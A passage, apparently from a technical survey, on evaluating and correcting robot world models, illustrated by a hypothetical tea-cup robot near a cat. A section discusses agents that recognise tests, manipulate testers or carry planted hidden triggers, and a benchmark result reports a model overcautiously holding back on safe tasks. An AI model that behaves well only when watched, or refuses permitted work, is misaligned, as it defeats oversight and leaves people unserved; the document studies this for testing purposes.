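| Data | Who produces them | Who judges what | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and deliberate wandering in homes with pets, at low speed | Trained operators, with the owner at a stop button | Sensors record contact, and the owner marks moments when the cat was distressed | Fast passes and most accidents |
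| Staged collisions in a test room, with plastic cups and a moving dummy cat | Early versions of the policy, with a safety operator | Sensors record force, and the operator records what the robot should have done | A real cat's reactions |
| Simulated homes, chosen by model error | Engineers | The simulator records contact | Anything nobody built |
| Clips from the learned simulator | An optimizer, and people who steer into trouble on purpose | Engineers reject impossible clips, a vet judges danger to the animal, and the household compares the safe ones | Dangers that the simulator doesn't predict |

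The engineers have to check the simulator's clips before anyone else sees them, because a household can't be expected to know that a cup should have tipped over. They should also keep some rejected clips as a record of where the simulator fails. Preferences can differ between households, but no household should be able to label an injury to the cat as safe.

The largest gap in the recordings is how a living cat reacts to a fast robot. Even 300 close passes without contact couldn't rule out a 1% risk per pass, and nobody should run those passes with a real cat. The recordings will also miss harm that happens after they end, as with the open front door.

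## Testing the model before release

The cup robot's developers know that their world model's training data don't show how a living cat reacts to a fast robot. Before release, they need to find out what else the model gets wrong and which errors could hurt someone. Wang and colleagues sort the evidence for this into four levels, and a good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at another.

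| Level | What the developers measure | A possible claim about the cup robot | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Predictions against outcomes | Predicted positions of a walking cat are within 10 cm after two seconds | The planner picks the cases where the error is larger |
| Planning | Whether the model allows and ranks the same plans as a trusted reference | The planner never accepts a route that touches the dummy cat | The brakes respond late |
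| Behavior | What happens when the robot acts | 3,000 crossings of the test room without contact | Real homes differ from the test room |
| Operation | Monitoring, recovery and updates over months | The emergency stop still works after each update | A hazard that no monitor watches for |

Every result also depends on the standard developers use to decide what counts as correct. Sensors in a test room measure the force on a dummy cat directly, but few rare events happen there. A simulator can replay the same second with a different action, but it may omit the same things as the model. A program that judges videos also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting each result with the standard used to judge it.

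### Replaying recorded actions

The simplest test uses recordings left out of the model's training data. The developers give the model the first camera image and the motor commands that followed, have it predict the later images, and compare its predictions with the recording. This tests the model without the planner.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way on 335 recordings of human hands and two kinds of robot. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In 275 recordings a person controlled the robot or used their own hands, and in the other 60 a learned policy controlled a robot. The human-operated recordings last about two minutes each and contain several attempts, about 40% of which fail. Without these failures, a model that had learned to predict success from data made up mostly of successes could score well.

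All seven models predicted the robot's own movements much better than those of the objects it handled. In one recording, the gripper misses a piece of fruit, but one model's video shows a successful grasp. On the AgiBot G2 robot, over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the position of the objects. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1.

A separate score measured whether the predicted result was right, such as whether the fruit ended up in the gripper. The five models tested on the G2 scored between 51 and 73 over the first 30 seconds and between 33 and 60 over whole recordings. A model can score well on movement and still predict the wrong result. In one example, the predicted movement scored 80.8, but the model predicted that a drawer would stay open when the real robot had closed it.

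The scores also depend on the robot. GE-Sim 2.0 did best overall on the G2, 19.9 points ahead of the next model, but its developers had pretrained it on a closely related robot. On a less similar robot, it led by 6.8 points. The cup robot's developers therefore need to run this test on their own hardware, even if the model has done well on another robot.

Replay can only test actions that somebody has recorded, so it can't test a fast pass by a real cat. Easy scenes can also inflate the prediction score. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) compared predicted with real outcomes in simulated robot tasks. Predictions were usually more accurate in successful attempts. A simple classifier given only the prediction accuracy could tell successes from failures with a score of 0.77 for one system and 0.88 for another, where 0.5 is chance. But these figures exclude the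 tasks in which failed attempts had the more accurate predictions. In many of those failures, the robot had stalled and almost nothing moved, which made the future easy to predict. The cup robot would likewise get an excellent prediction score by standing still in a dark hallway, so its developers should score the moments around contact separately.

### Calibration near the cat and for the chosen plans

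A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. To check this, the developers sort $N$ predictions into groups by stated probability. For each group $b$ they compare the average prediction $\bar p_b$ with the observed frequency $f_b$, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions $n_b$ in the group:

$$\text{average gap} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b - f_b\big| .$$

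Wang and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately by type of hazard, severity and how far ahead the model is predicting, because the average error can be small even when the model is badly wrong about one hazard. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 predictions concern cups and furniture and are perfectly calibrated. The other 100 concern the cat, and the model gives each a 1% chance of contact when the true frequency is 20%. The average gap is only 0.19 percentage points, although the model underestimates the risk to the cat by a factor of 20.

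A model can be calibrated and still not help the robot decide when to wait. The robot's cameras can't distinguish a calm cat from a restless one, and the robot would touch the cat on 21% of close passes overall. A model that predicts a 21% chance of contact for every pass is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't show which passes are riskier.

The plans that the planner selects should be tested separately, because a model can be well calibrated across all plans and still underestimate the risk of the selected ones. Suppose the model predicts a 1% risk of hitting the cat for each of 1,000 routes. Of these, 990 cross open floor and have a true risk of 0.5%, while ten run past the cat's basket and have a true risk of 50%. The expected number of collisions is 4.95 + 5, or about ten in 1,000, so the 1% prediction is well calibrated across the full set. But if the routes past the basket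 are the fastest, a planner that picks the fastest route rated at 1% will choose one of them and have a 50% chance of hitting the cat.

The driving system SAFER had a similar problem. Its model predicted recorded collisions well but predicted few of the collisions SAFER itself had. The cup robot's developers should record the predicted risk of every plan the robot carries out in the test room and compare it with what happens. If the planner is allowed to accept at most a 5% risk of touching the dummy cat, but the robot touches it on 15% of trips, the model isn't calibrated for the plans the planner chooses, even if its overall score is good.

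### Does the error change a decision?

Wang and colleagues define an indicator for decision-critical errors, which change a choice that matters for safety:

$$\mathrm{DCE}(M,M')=\mathbf 1\big[G(M,z,\mathcal A)\neq G(M',z,\mathcal A)\big].$$

Here $M$ is a reference model, $M'$ is the model under test, $z$ is the robot's internal state and $\mathcal A$ is a fixed set of candidate plans. $G$ lists the relations the developers care about. The indicator is 1 if the two models differ on any of these relations and 0 otherwise.

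For the cup robot, let $G$ record which routes have at most a 5% risk of contact and which of those is fastest. The table compares two models with a reference.

| Route | Time | Reference risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the table | 14 s | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Across the middle | 11 s | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Past the cat | 8 s | 20% | 45% | 4% |

Model A is wrong about every route, by ten percentage points on average. But the same two routes are acceptable under Model A as under the reference, and the robot chooses the same one, across the middle, so the indicator is 0. Model B is more dangerous, even though its average error is about five points and it is wrong only about the route past the cat. The error makes that route look acceptable, and the robot takes it because it is the fastest, so the indicator is 1.

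Wang and colleagues recommend running the same candidate plans, from the same starting state, in both the learned model and a reference, which can be an independent simulator or a controlled test area. Developers can then measure how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one available. With model B, the robot's risk of contact is 20% instead of 2%. No standard version of this test exists yet.

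Testers should also count the model's two kinds of error separately. The error indicator is 1 whether the model accepts a dangerous route or rejects a safe one, but rejecting a safe route may only delay the agent by a few seconds. Testers should also check the list of candidate routes. If a cat is in the way and the planner never proposes waiting for it to move, even a perfect model may have only dangerous routes to choose from.

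### Searching for plans the model overrates

A fixed list of candidates can miss exactly the plan that a powerful planner would find. The developers should therefore have an optimizer search for plans $a$ that maximize

$$\hat J(a)-J_{\text{ref}}(a),$$

the amount by which the model's score exceeds the reference score. They can run thousands of these searches in an independent simulator, then repeat the worst cases in the test room with a dummy cat and a padded robot.

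Developers can also make the robot's planner search harder than it will in the home, with more candidates, more rounds and a longer horizon. Suppose that with 100 candidate routes, the chosen route has a predicted risk of 2% and a measured risk of 3%, but with 10,000 routes, the predicted risk falls to 0.1% and the measured risk rises to 12%. The extra search is then finding errors in the model instead of better routes, and they should limit the search or repair the model before release.

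Another option is to train several models and look for plans on which they disagree. This takes less work because it needs no reference, but models trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. The formula for a safe horizon can't replace the search either, because it requires the model's worst error, which the developers are still trying to find.

Finding a plan that the model rates far too highly proves that the model has a fault, but doesn't show how often that fault would cause harm in a home. If a search finds no such plan, that is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

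### Using a learned simulator to judge a policy

A learned simulator can also be used to test the policy, and it can run thousands of deliveries overnight. Wang and colleagues describe WorldGym, which evaluates robot policies inside a world model and measures how well its ranking of them matches a reference ranking. A good match would help developers choose between policies, but it wouldn't show that the best one is safe to release.

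The hallucinated fruit grasp shows how a simulator used to compare policies could rank them wrongly. Suppose a slow policy picks up a real cup in 90 of 100 attempts and a fast one in 70. The simulator wrongly counts half of the slow policy's misses and all of the fast policy's as successes. The slow policy then scores 95 and the fast one 100, so the developers release the fast policy, even though it fails more often with real cups.

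The 60 policy-controlled recordings in WorldOracle suggest that current models are not yet good enough to approve a robot for release. IRASim scored highest at predicting the physical result, with 62 out of 100, but its lead over GE-Sim 2.0, which scored 57, is within the margin of error. GE-Sim 2.0 followed the movements much more accurately. A learned simulator is still useful for finding suspicious cases to repeat with a real robot. It should be trained on different data from the policy, so that the two are less likely to have the same gaps.

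### Testing the model implied by behavior

Developers release some robots with only a policy, so they have no separate world model to test. They can still try to infer an implicit model from the policy's behavior.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each network had to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly 100% of each network's top predictions were legal turns. The researchers then tested whether the networks had learned a consistent map.

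Legal next moves are weak evidence that a world model is accurate. The paper gives the example of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The paper therefore adds two tests that cover more than the next move. In the *compression* test for street routes, two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. In the *distinction* test, routes to different places should allow different continuations. A perfect map scores 1 on both tests. A network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 for compression, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

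The researchers exposed the weakness by forcing detours. The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions on 99% of rides without detours, 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still gave valid directions on 74% of rides when they replaced 75% of its turns.

The cup robot's developers can use the same idea to check that the robot treats a cat behind the sofa the same way whether the cat came from the kitchen or the hall. They can also push the robot off its route during a delivery and see whether it still keeps away from the cat.

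#### A good map can still produce bad directions

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from recovering the street map. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a highly accurate map inside the network trained on random walks. They could read 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they artificially activated one intersection and entered a legal move, on 77% of streets the activity for the correct next intersection grew most.

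According to their analysis, the network made errors because the signal for its current position sometimes weakened and overlapping signals for other intersections took over. Removing this interference cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and found that the network had correctly located the shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

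This is strong evidence that a failed behavioral test doesn't prove the map is bad, at least for this network, which had already done best in the tests of Vafa and colleagues. A robot with a perfect map can still run over the cat if it loses track of its position, so whether the fault lies in the map or the tracking matters less for deciding whether to release the robot than for deciding how to repair it. Extra recordings of the room may not help if the fault is in the tracking.

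The failures also show which situations to test. They were most likely when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the stress test. A test based on typical deliveries could similarly miss how the cup robot behaves after a long series of detours.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests how a model adapts to new tasks. The researchers specify which facts make up the state, then give the model small datasets in which the right answer depends only on those facts. The cup robot's developers could teach its model a new task, such as predicting which cups the cat can reach, and check whether the model generalizes from the cat's position or from irrelevant details such as the rug.

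#### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof includes a method for extracting that model from the agent's choices alone.

In a simplified example, the developers ask a robot to plan 100 passes by a dummy cat and offer it two ways to succeed, either with at most $k$ passes ending in contact or with more than $k$. A capable robot chooses the more likely option. If it switches from the second to the first when $k$ reaches 2, its behavior implies a contact probability of about 2%. The developers can tell which option the robot has chosen from its first action, so it doesn't have to make the passes.

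Let $P$ be the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the extracted estimate. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ successive steps, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

More capable agents therefore need more accurate models, but the guarantee is weak for rare events. With $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate of a 1% probability could be wrong by up to 1.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, such as killing the cat on a close pass, the error could be almost 50 times the probability. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn such unlikely transitions, so a robot can be very capable without knowing about the most serious dangers.

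The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything and can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible harm. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their environment and to less general agents. With the new method, the error shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. But the original paper proves that no useful model can be extracted from an agent known only to be good at achieving immediate results, so developers of a simple policy that reacts from moment to moment can't rely on extraction.

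### Who bears the errors

Suppose the robot meets a person or object in its path 1,000 times, and the developers count how often the model fails to predict a contact. The average failure rate over all these tests can hide a danger to one group.

| In the robot's path | Encounters | Missed contacts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Children | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Cats | 20 | 8 | 40% |
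| All | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% |

The model is right 98.4% of the time, but this is mostly because adults make up 90% of the encounters. It is 90 times as likely to miss a contact in an encounter with a cat as in one with an adult. The developers should set a limit for each group and hold back the robot if any group exceeds its limit. Otherwise, they could improve the average by adding more tests with adults while the risk to children and cats stays the same.

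Tests should also separate groups of people who move differently or suffer more from the same contact. A crawling baby is closer to the wheels than a ten-year-old, and someone with a walking frame may be unable to step aside. Tests should separate types of property too, because a model that predicts wooden furniture well may predict a glass vase poorly.

Small groups need more tests. With eight misses in 20 encounters, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 19% to 64%. That is enough to reject the model but far too imprecise to compare it with a slightly better one. Wang and colleagues recommend a standard record for every evaluation, including who or what is at risk, how severe each hazard is and how many opportunities for harm the test contained. If the record lists no opportunities for harm to cats, developers know the test provides no direct evidence about them.

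### How many clean runs are enough?

If each independent run causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The developers need about 30,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below one in 10,000. A robot that passes the cat 20 times a day would take just over four years to complete them, while 100 robots would take 15 days. If one run causes harm, the required total rises to about 47,000. The developers would need 300,000 clean passes to rule out a one-in-100,000 chance of killing the cat on each pass.

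The bound applies to each group separately. If 29,000 of the 30,000 clean runs involved adults and 1,000 involved a dummy cat, the bound for contact with the dummy is looser, at 0.3%.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose the robot fails only in homes whose floors its sensors misread. A thousand runs in each of 30 homes then give little more information than one run in each. If no run fails, the developers can only conclude that the fault probably affects fewer than 10% of homes. Similarly, results from an old version of the model may not apply to an updated one.

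Developers can learn more from each run by recording how close the robot came to the dummy cat, how often it came within, say, five centimeters, and how hard it touched anything. These near misses are much more common than injuries, so they reveal a problem sooner. But estimating injuries from near misses requires an assumption about how often near misses lead to injuries. A simulator could finish 30,000 runs overnight, but the resulting bound would apply only to harm in the simulator.

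The developers also need to report how many deliveries the robot completed. A robot that stops whenever it sees anything move could finish all 30,000 runs without contact and without delivering a cup.

### What public benchmarks leave out

Developers can't use most existing benchmarks (standard sets of tests) to find out whether a wrong prediction led to a bad action. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 benchmarks for robots, other embodied agents and world models. Of these, 113 measure how often an agent completes a task, and 43 score predictions or generated videos without acting on them. Only four turn predictions into actions and score the result.

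Benchmarks almost never measure counterfactual predictions, meaning predictions of what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. This is a serious safety gap because a planner relies on such predictions whenever it compares two routes. Only 11 of the 160 directly compare robots that use world models with robots that don't. The survey covers whether world models improve performance, not whether they are safe, but a developer looking for a ready-made safety test faces the same gaps.

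*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions about hazards more directly. Its benchmark has 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks, set in homes, workplaces and public places. A model must decide whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with safeguards. In the sequence tasks, it can also recover from a failure or call for human help. To pass, it must choose the right type of response, identify any danger and propose a workable next step.

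Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 16 models tested, passed 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. Most of its wrong choices between proceeding and holding back were overcautious. It proceeded in fewer than 5% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question, safeguards or human help, but held back in more than 40% of the cases where it was safe to proceed. Some smaller models built for robots were not cautious enough. RoboBrain 2.0 7B proceeded in 88% of the sequences where it should have held back.

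In sequences that called for safeguards, GPT-6 Astra proposed an inadequate response 27% of the time even after it had identified the risk and chosen the right type of response. The cup robot could likewise recognize that a cat is close but slow down too little.

The models only described what they would do, so these scores don't measure how often a robot would hurt anyone. Cui and colleagues used generated images because many of the hazards would be too dangerous to stage. No model had to control a robot or use a world model to predict the consequences of its actions. A low score is still a good reason not to let a model make safety decisions alone, but a high score couldn't replace tests with the actual robot.

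### Could the robot recognize the test?

All these tests assume that the robot behaves the same way when it is not being tested, but a capable agent might learn to tell when it is being tested. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) considers this problem for an advanced AI in a simulation based on observations of the real world. The simulation could include the fact that people test AI systems in simulations, so the agent could work out that it is in one. If its goal concerns the real world, it might then try to manipulate the people running the test.

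Hibbard proposes defining the agent's goal entirely in terms of the simulation. The agent then has no reason to behave well just to get released, because its goal involves nothing in the real world. It could still offer to help the testers in return for changes to the simulation, so Hibbard also proposes that nobody look at the results until the simulation has finished.

The argument works for an agent whose goal is exactly what its designers wrote down. It is less convincing for a policy that developers train and test in simulation and then release. The cup robot is supposed to pursue the same goal in simulation and in the real world, so a version whose goal covers only simulated cups would be a different agent from the one they want to sell. Training also doesn't guarantee that the policy has the goal they intended. If they keep only the versions that pass the tests, they may select a policy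 that is good at passing tests, whether or not it has that goal.

A robot can behave differently after release than it did in testing, even if it doesn't understand that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues cite research on hidden triggers in reinforcement learning, where a policy behaves normally until it encounters a particular signal. This research shows that a policy can pass ordinary tests and still behave differently when one detail changes. Attackers plant these triggers on purpose, so the research doesn't show that robots learn to recognize tests by themselves.

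If a technician in a yellow vest presses the stop button whenever the cup robot gets too close to the dummy cat, the robot may learn to be careful only around yellow vests. The developers can check for this by repeating the scene with and without the vest, the floor markings and the other signs of a test. If the robot stays 40 cm from the dummy when the technician wears the vest but only 15 cm when nobody does, the earlier results don't apply to a home.

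The developers could also examine the robot's internal state, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network, to see whether it distinguishes the test room from a home. Finding a difference would prove little on its own, because the two places look different. The developers would also have to alter the part of the internal state that differs and see whether the robot then passes closer to the cat.

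## Correcting the errors that tests find

Suppose tests show that the cup robot's model predicts a 4% risk of contact on the fast route past the cat, but the robot touches the dummy cat on 20% of runs. The developers can collect more data about such passes, ask people to correct the model's predictions, or make the planner rely less on the model near cats. Collecting more data works best when they can repeat the failure without hurting anyone. People can correct the predictions only if they can see the error in a clip. Changing the planner is quickest, but it leaves the model's error in place.

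The developers should check their existing recordings before trying any of these. In the Wall task, most failures came from positions stored at half their true values, and more data with the same mistake would not have helped. If the released robot carries only a policy, the developers must also retrain it after correcting the model, because the old policy still reflects the model's old predictions.

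### More data where the model is wrong

The most direct way to correct an error is to collect new recordings, and the number needed depends on what the model has to learn. To estimate how often something rare happens, developers need to see it happen. With $k$ accidents in the data, the standard error of the estimated accident rate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate itself, so developers need about 25 accidents to bring the standard error down to 20% of the rate. If accidents happen on 1% of passes, that means about 2,500 passes. If accidents are rarer, developers need more passes to record the same 25.

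Making 25 contacts takes a few days of work with a dummy cat but would be unacceptable with a real one. The developers can therefore use new data freely to correct errors on the robot's side, such as how far it slides on a waxed floor or when a full cup tips over.

Sometimes a model can learn more from the same recordings. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published world model of a four-legged robot and trained it in two ways. One version learned to predict the next step from the recorded state. The other learned from rollouts of its own predictions, so training also penalized errors that built up along the way. Singh tested both versions on ten recorded episodes, holding out each one in turn. The single-step version did worse over 368 steps on every episode, with an error 5.9 times as large on average, though it was slightly better at predicting one step ahead. Training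 on rollouts can therefore reduce errors that grow without requiring new recordings, although the evidence comes from one robot, one gait and 200 seconds of data. The model still can't learn anything that the recordings leave out, such as how cats behave.

### Asking people which prediction is realistic

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) proposes a way to repair a world model when collecting more recordings would be too dangerous or expensive. People compare two short rollouts generated by the model and pick the more realistic one. People who can't steer a robot can still make this judgment, for example by noticing that a cup passes through a table.

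The method turns these choices into training data for the world model itself. Let $\sigma=(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_H)$ be a short rollout. The world model $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, gives it the log-likelihood

$$\ell_\theta(\sigma)=\log p_\theta(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)+\dots+\log p_\theta(s_H\mid s_{H-1},a_{H-1}),$$

which is high if the model considers every step likely. The predicted probability that a person picks $\sigma^0$ over $\sigma^1$ is

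$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}},$$

and training minimizes the sum of $-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$ over all the labeled pairs. DROPJ used the same formula for the probability of a preference, with the total reward where $\ell_\theta$ stands here. Replacing the reward model with the likelihood means that each label changes what the model predicts will happen, while the goal stays the same.

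In the experiments, each rollout was a single step. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a cup sliding through the edge of a tray and 0.1 to the cup tipping over, the formula gives a 14% chance (0.1/0.7) that a person picks the tipping cup. When the person picks the tipping cup, training raises the probability of tipping relative to sliding through.

People's feedback can correct a world model or make it worse, depending on the question they are asked. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two rollouts in a maze with the same start and goal, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three by going through a wall. A person asked which is *better* may well choose the short one, and training on that answer would make the model more confident that agents can walk through walls. The same person would choose the long one if asked which is more *realistic*. The cup robot's owner would probably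 also call a clip better if the cat leaps aside and the tea arrives early, whether or not that is realistic.

Drawing pairs at random wastes most of the labels on steps the model already predicts well. RENEW therefore trains several copies of the model, called an *ensemble*, and measures how much their predictions differ. It starts more rollouts from the states where the predictions differ most and chooses the actions at random. After each round of labeling, it retrains the copies and measures the disagreement again.

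The main test of repair used mazes. Each copy first learned from 500 recorded steps, and then the ensemble received 1,600 labels. The table gives the share of all possible steps that the model predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before the repair | Pairs from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
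| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On the 10 × 10 maze, RENEW cut the share of wrong predictions from 12.4% to 2.8%. Its lead over random pairs shrank from 6.8 percentage points on the smallest maze to 1.7 on the largest, with the same number of labels.

The labels in these experiments came from a program rather than a person. The program knew the true next state and always picked the closer prediction, so the labels contained no mistakes. Anyone who has such a program could give the model the true next state directly. Each label also carries little information. A model trained only on labels needed about a million of them to match the accuracy of one trained on about a thousand recorded steps, so the method is plausible only for repairing a model that is already mostly right.

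The mazes and puzzles were small, with a limited number of distinct states. RENEW was also tested on two simple control tasks with continuous positions and speeds, which are closer to a robot's situation. On these tasks, random pairs did better than RENEW in one of the two settings tested, the one with more training updates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, but they didn't run a planner in the repaired model to see whether the planner still exploited errors.

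The cup robot raises a further problem that the mazes couldn't reveal, because every action in a maze has only one possible result. If a real cat jumps aside on 80% of close passes and stays put on 20%, both outcomes are realistic, but people asked to pick one may pick the jump every time. Training on those labels would then push the predicted probability of the cat staying put, the outcome that matters most, toward zero, because the loss keeps falling as that probability falls. People should be able to answer "both could happen", and the developers should use their labels to remove impossible events and take the frequencies of possible ones from recordings.

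RENEW also looks for errors only where the copies disagree. The developers should add pairs from every situation where a test found an error, even if the copies agree there.

### Making the planner distrust the model

A planner can allow for errors that nobody has repaired. Choosing as if uncertain predictions will turn out badly is called *pessimism*. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

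$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ estimates how wrong the model is about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

In plan A, the robot squeezes past the cat, with a predicted reward of 10 and $u=4$. In plan B, it goes around the table, with a predicted reward of 7 and $u=0.5$. At $\lambda=1$, A scores 6 and B scores 6.5, so the robot goes around the table. At $\lambda=0.5$, A scores 8 and B scores 6.75, so it squeezes past the cat. The choice flips at $\lambda\approx0.86$, and the developers can't determine from the model whether $\lambda$ should be above or below that value.

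Theory suggests a value for $\lambda$. A policy's total reward in the model differs from its real total by the sum of the model's one-step errors, each weighted by how much it changes the value of what follows. If $u$ is at least as large as the true one-step error for every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's real total is at least as high as its penalized total. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough. This is about 332 for Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, and a planner with so large a penalty would avoid almost everything.

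Practitioners therefore tune $\lambda$, and they have no $u$ with the required property. Yu and colleagues trained an ensemble in which each model also predicts how widely the next state may vary, and used the largest of these predicted standard deviations as $u$. They write that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, but it helped in their experiments. In a simulated task where an agent had to learn to jump from recordings of running only, the penalty raised the average score from 2,971 to 4,017.

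Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line instead. Their detector takes the largest difference between any two models in an ensemble,

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert,$$

and calls the state and action *unknown* if this exceeds a threshold. An imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step has a reward of $-\kappa$. The real robot has no such state and doesn't brake when it enters unknown territory. HALT only makes plans that lead there look terrible, so that the planner picks others.

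Learning was steady with this safeguard, but without it, performance in several of the simulated tasks fell after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, as the policy adapted to the model's errors. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a closely related method, which ends the rollout and sets all later rewards to 0. This is pessimistic only where the alternatives are worth more than 0. In a task that consists mainly of avoiding penalties, ending early could score higher than continuing.

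Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground. This is an advantage in a simulator, but a single risky pass can kill a cat, so a hard boundary suits irreversible harm better. The developers should also apply pessimism to the safety cost as well as the reward. If the model predicts a 4% risk of contact and the uncertainty is ten percentage points, the planner should treat the risk as 14% and reject the route under a 5% limit, even if that route would deliver the tea sooner.

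### Why several models can agree and be wrong

All of this depends on $u$ being large where the model is wrong. If the models in an ensemble all learned from recordings without animals, they may all predict that a sleeping cat behaves like a cushion. Plan A might then have $u=1$ instead of 4. At $\lambda=1$, it would score 9 against 6.5 for going around, so the robot would choose it. The developers would need a $\lambda$ above 6 to make the robot go around.

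Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured this in a simulated task where a round pusher moves a block, using an ensemble of three predictors built on the same fixed image-processing network. They changed the world in the middle of a run and compared the result with an identical run without the change. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, below its 5% false-alarm rate when nothing had changed. New lighting, which doesn't affect how the block moves, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

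This happened because the predictors had learned to make little use of motion. Each received three successive images, but removing all motion from the first two changed the error by less than 3%. All the training data had the same friction, so the predictors didn't need information about how the block slid. On the slippery floor, that motion was the evidence that something was different. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help, because none of its models would have any information about friction that could make their predictions differ.

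Comparing each prediction with the next real image worked better, and the difference between them doubled on the slippery floor. This check can't judge a plan before the robot starts to carry it out, but a robot could notice on its first meter of waxed floor that it slides too far, and slow down before it reaches the cat. The experiment covers one task and one type of model. The three predictors also had far less training than the published version, although the finding about motion held for that version too.

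Disagreement also becomes less useful further into a rollout. In the same experiments, its rank correlation with the true error (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth, even though the world had not changed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 for a similar model when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when they were random. A planner that searches widely will propose many actions like the random ones.

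*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure in the kind of model that Dreamer agents use. Long rollouts tended to drift back toward familiar situations, where the ensemble agrees, even though the real environment would have developed differently. The uncertainty shrank while the error stayed high. If the familiar situations were also rewarding, the model predicted too much reward. For the cup robot, such a rollout might start beside a restless cat and gradually turn into an ordinary delivery across an empty floor. Khan and Šiljak looked for the same pattern in their model and found that disagreement kept growing, so the drift doesn't affect every design.

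An ensemble can also rank errors well but understate their size. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a penalty like MOPO's to train policies for real robots from recordings. When Singh tested the world model released with it, the ensemble's disagreement over 100 steps had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. But only 4.6% of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated model. One reason is that the software starts every model's next step from the ensemble's average prediction, which discards the disagreement built up so far. When each model continued from its own prediction, the share rose to 33%.

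Multiplying the predicted spread by a factor fitted to each horizon restored the expected 68% of errors within one standard deviation, but errors beyond two standard deviations, which are the ones that can injure people, remained too common. Singh didn't train a policy, so the study doesn't show how understating the spread affects an agent in practice.

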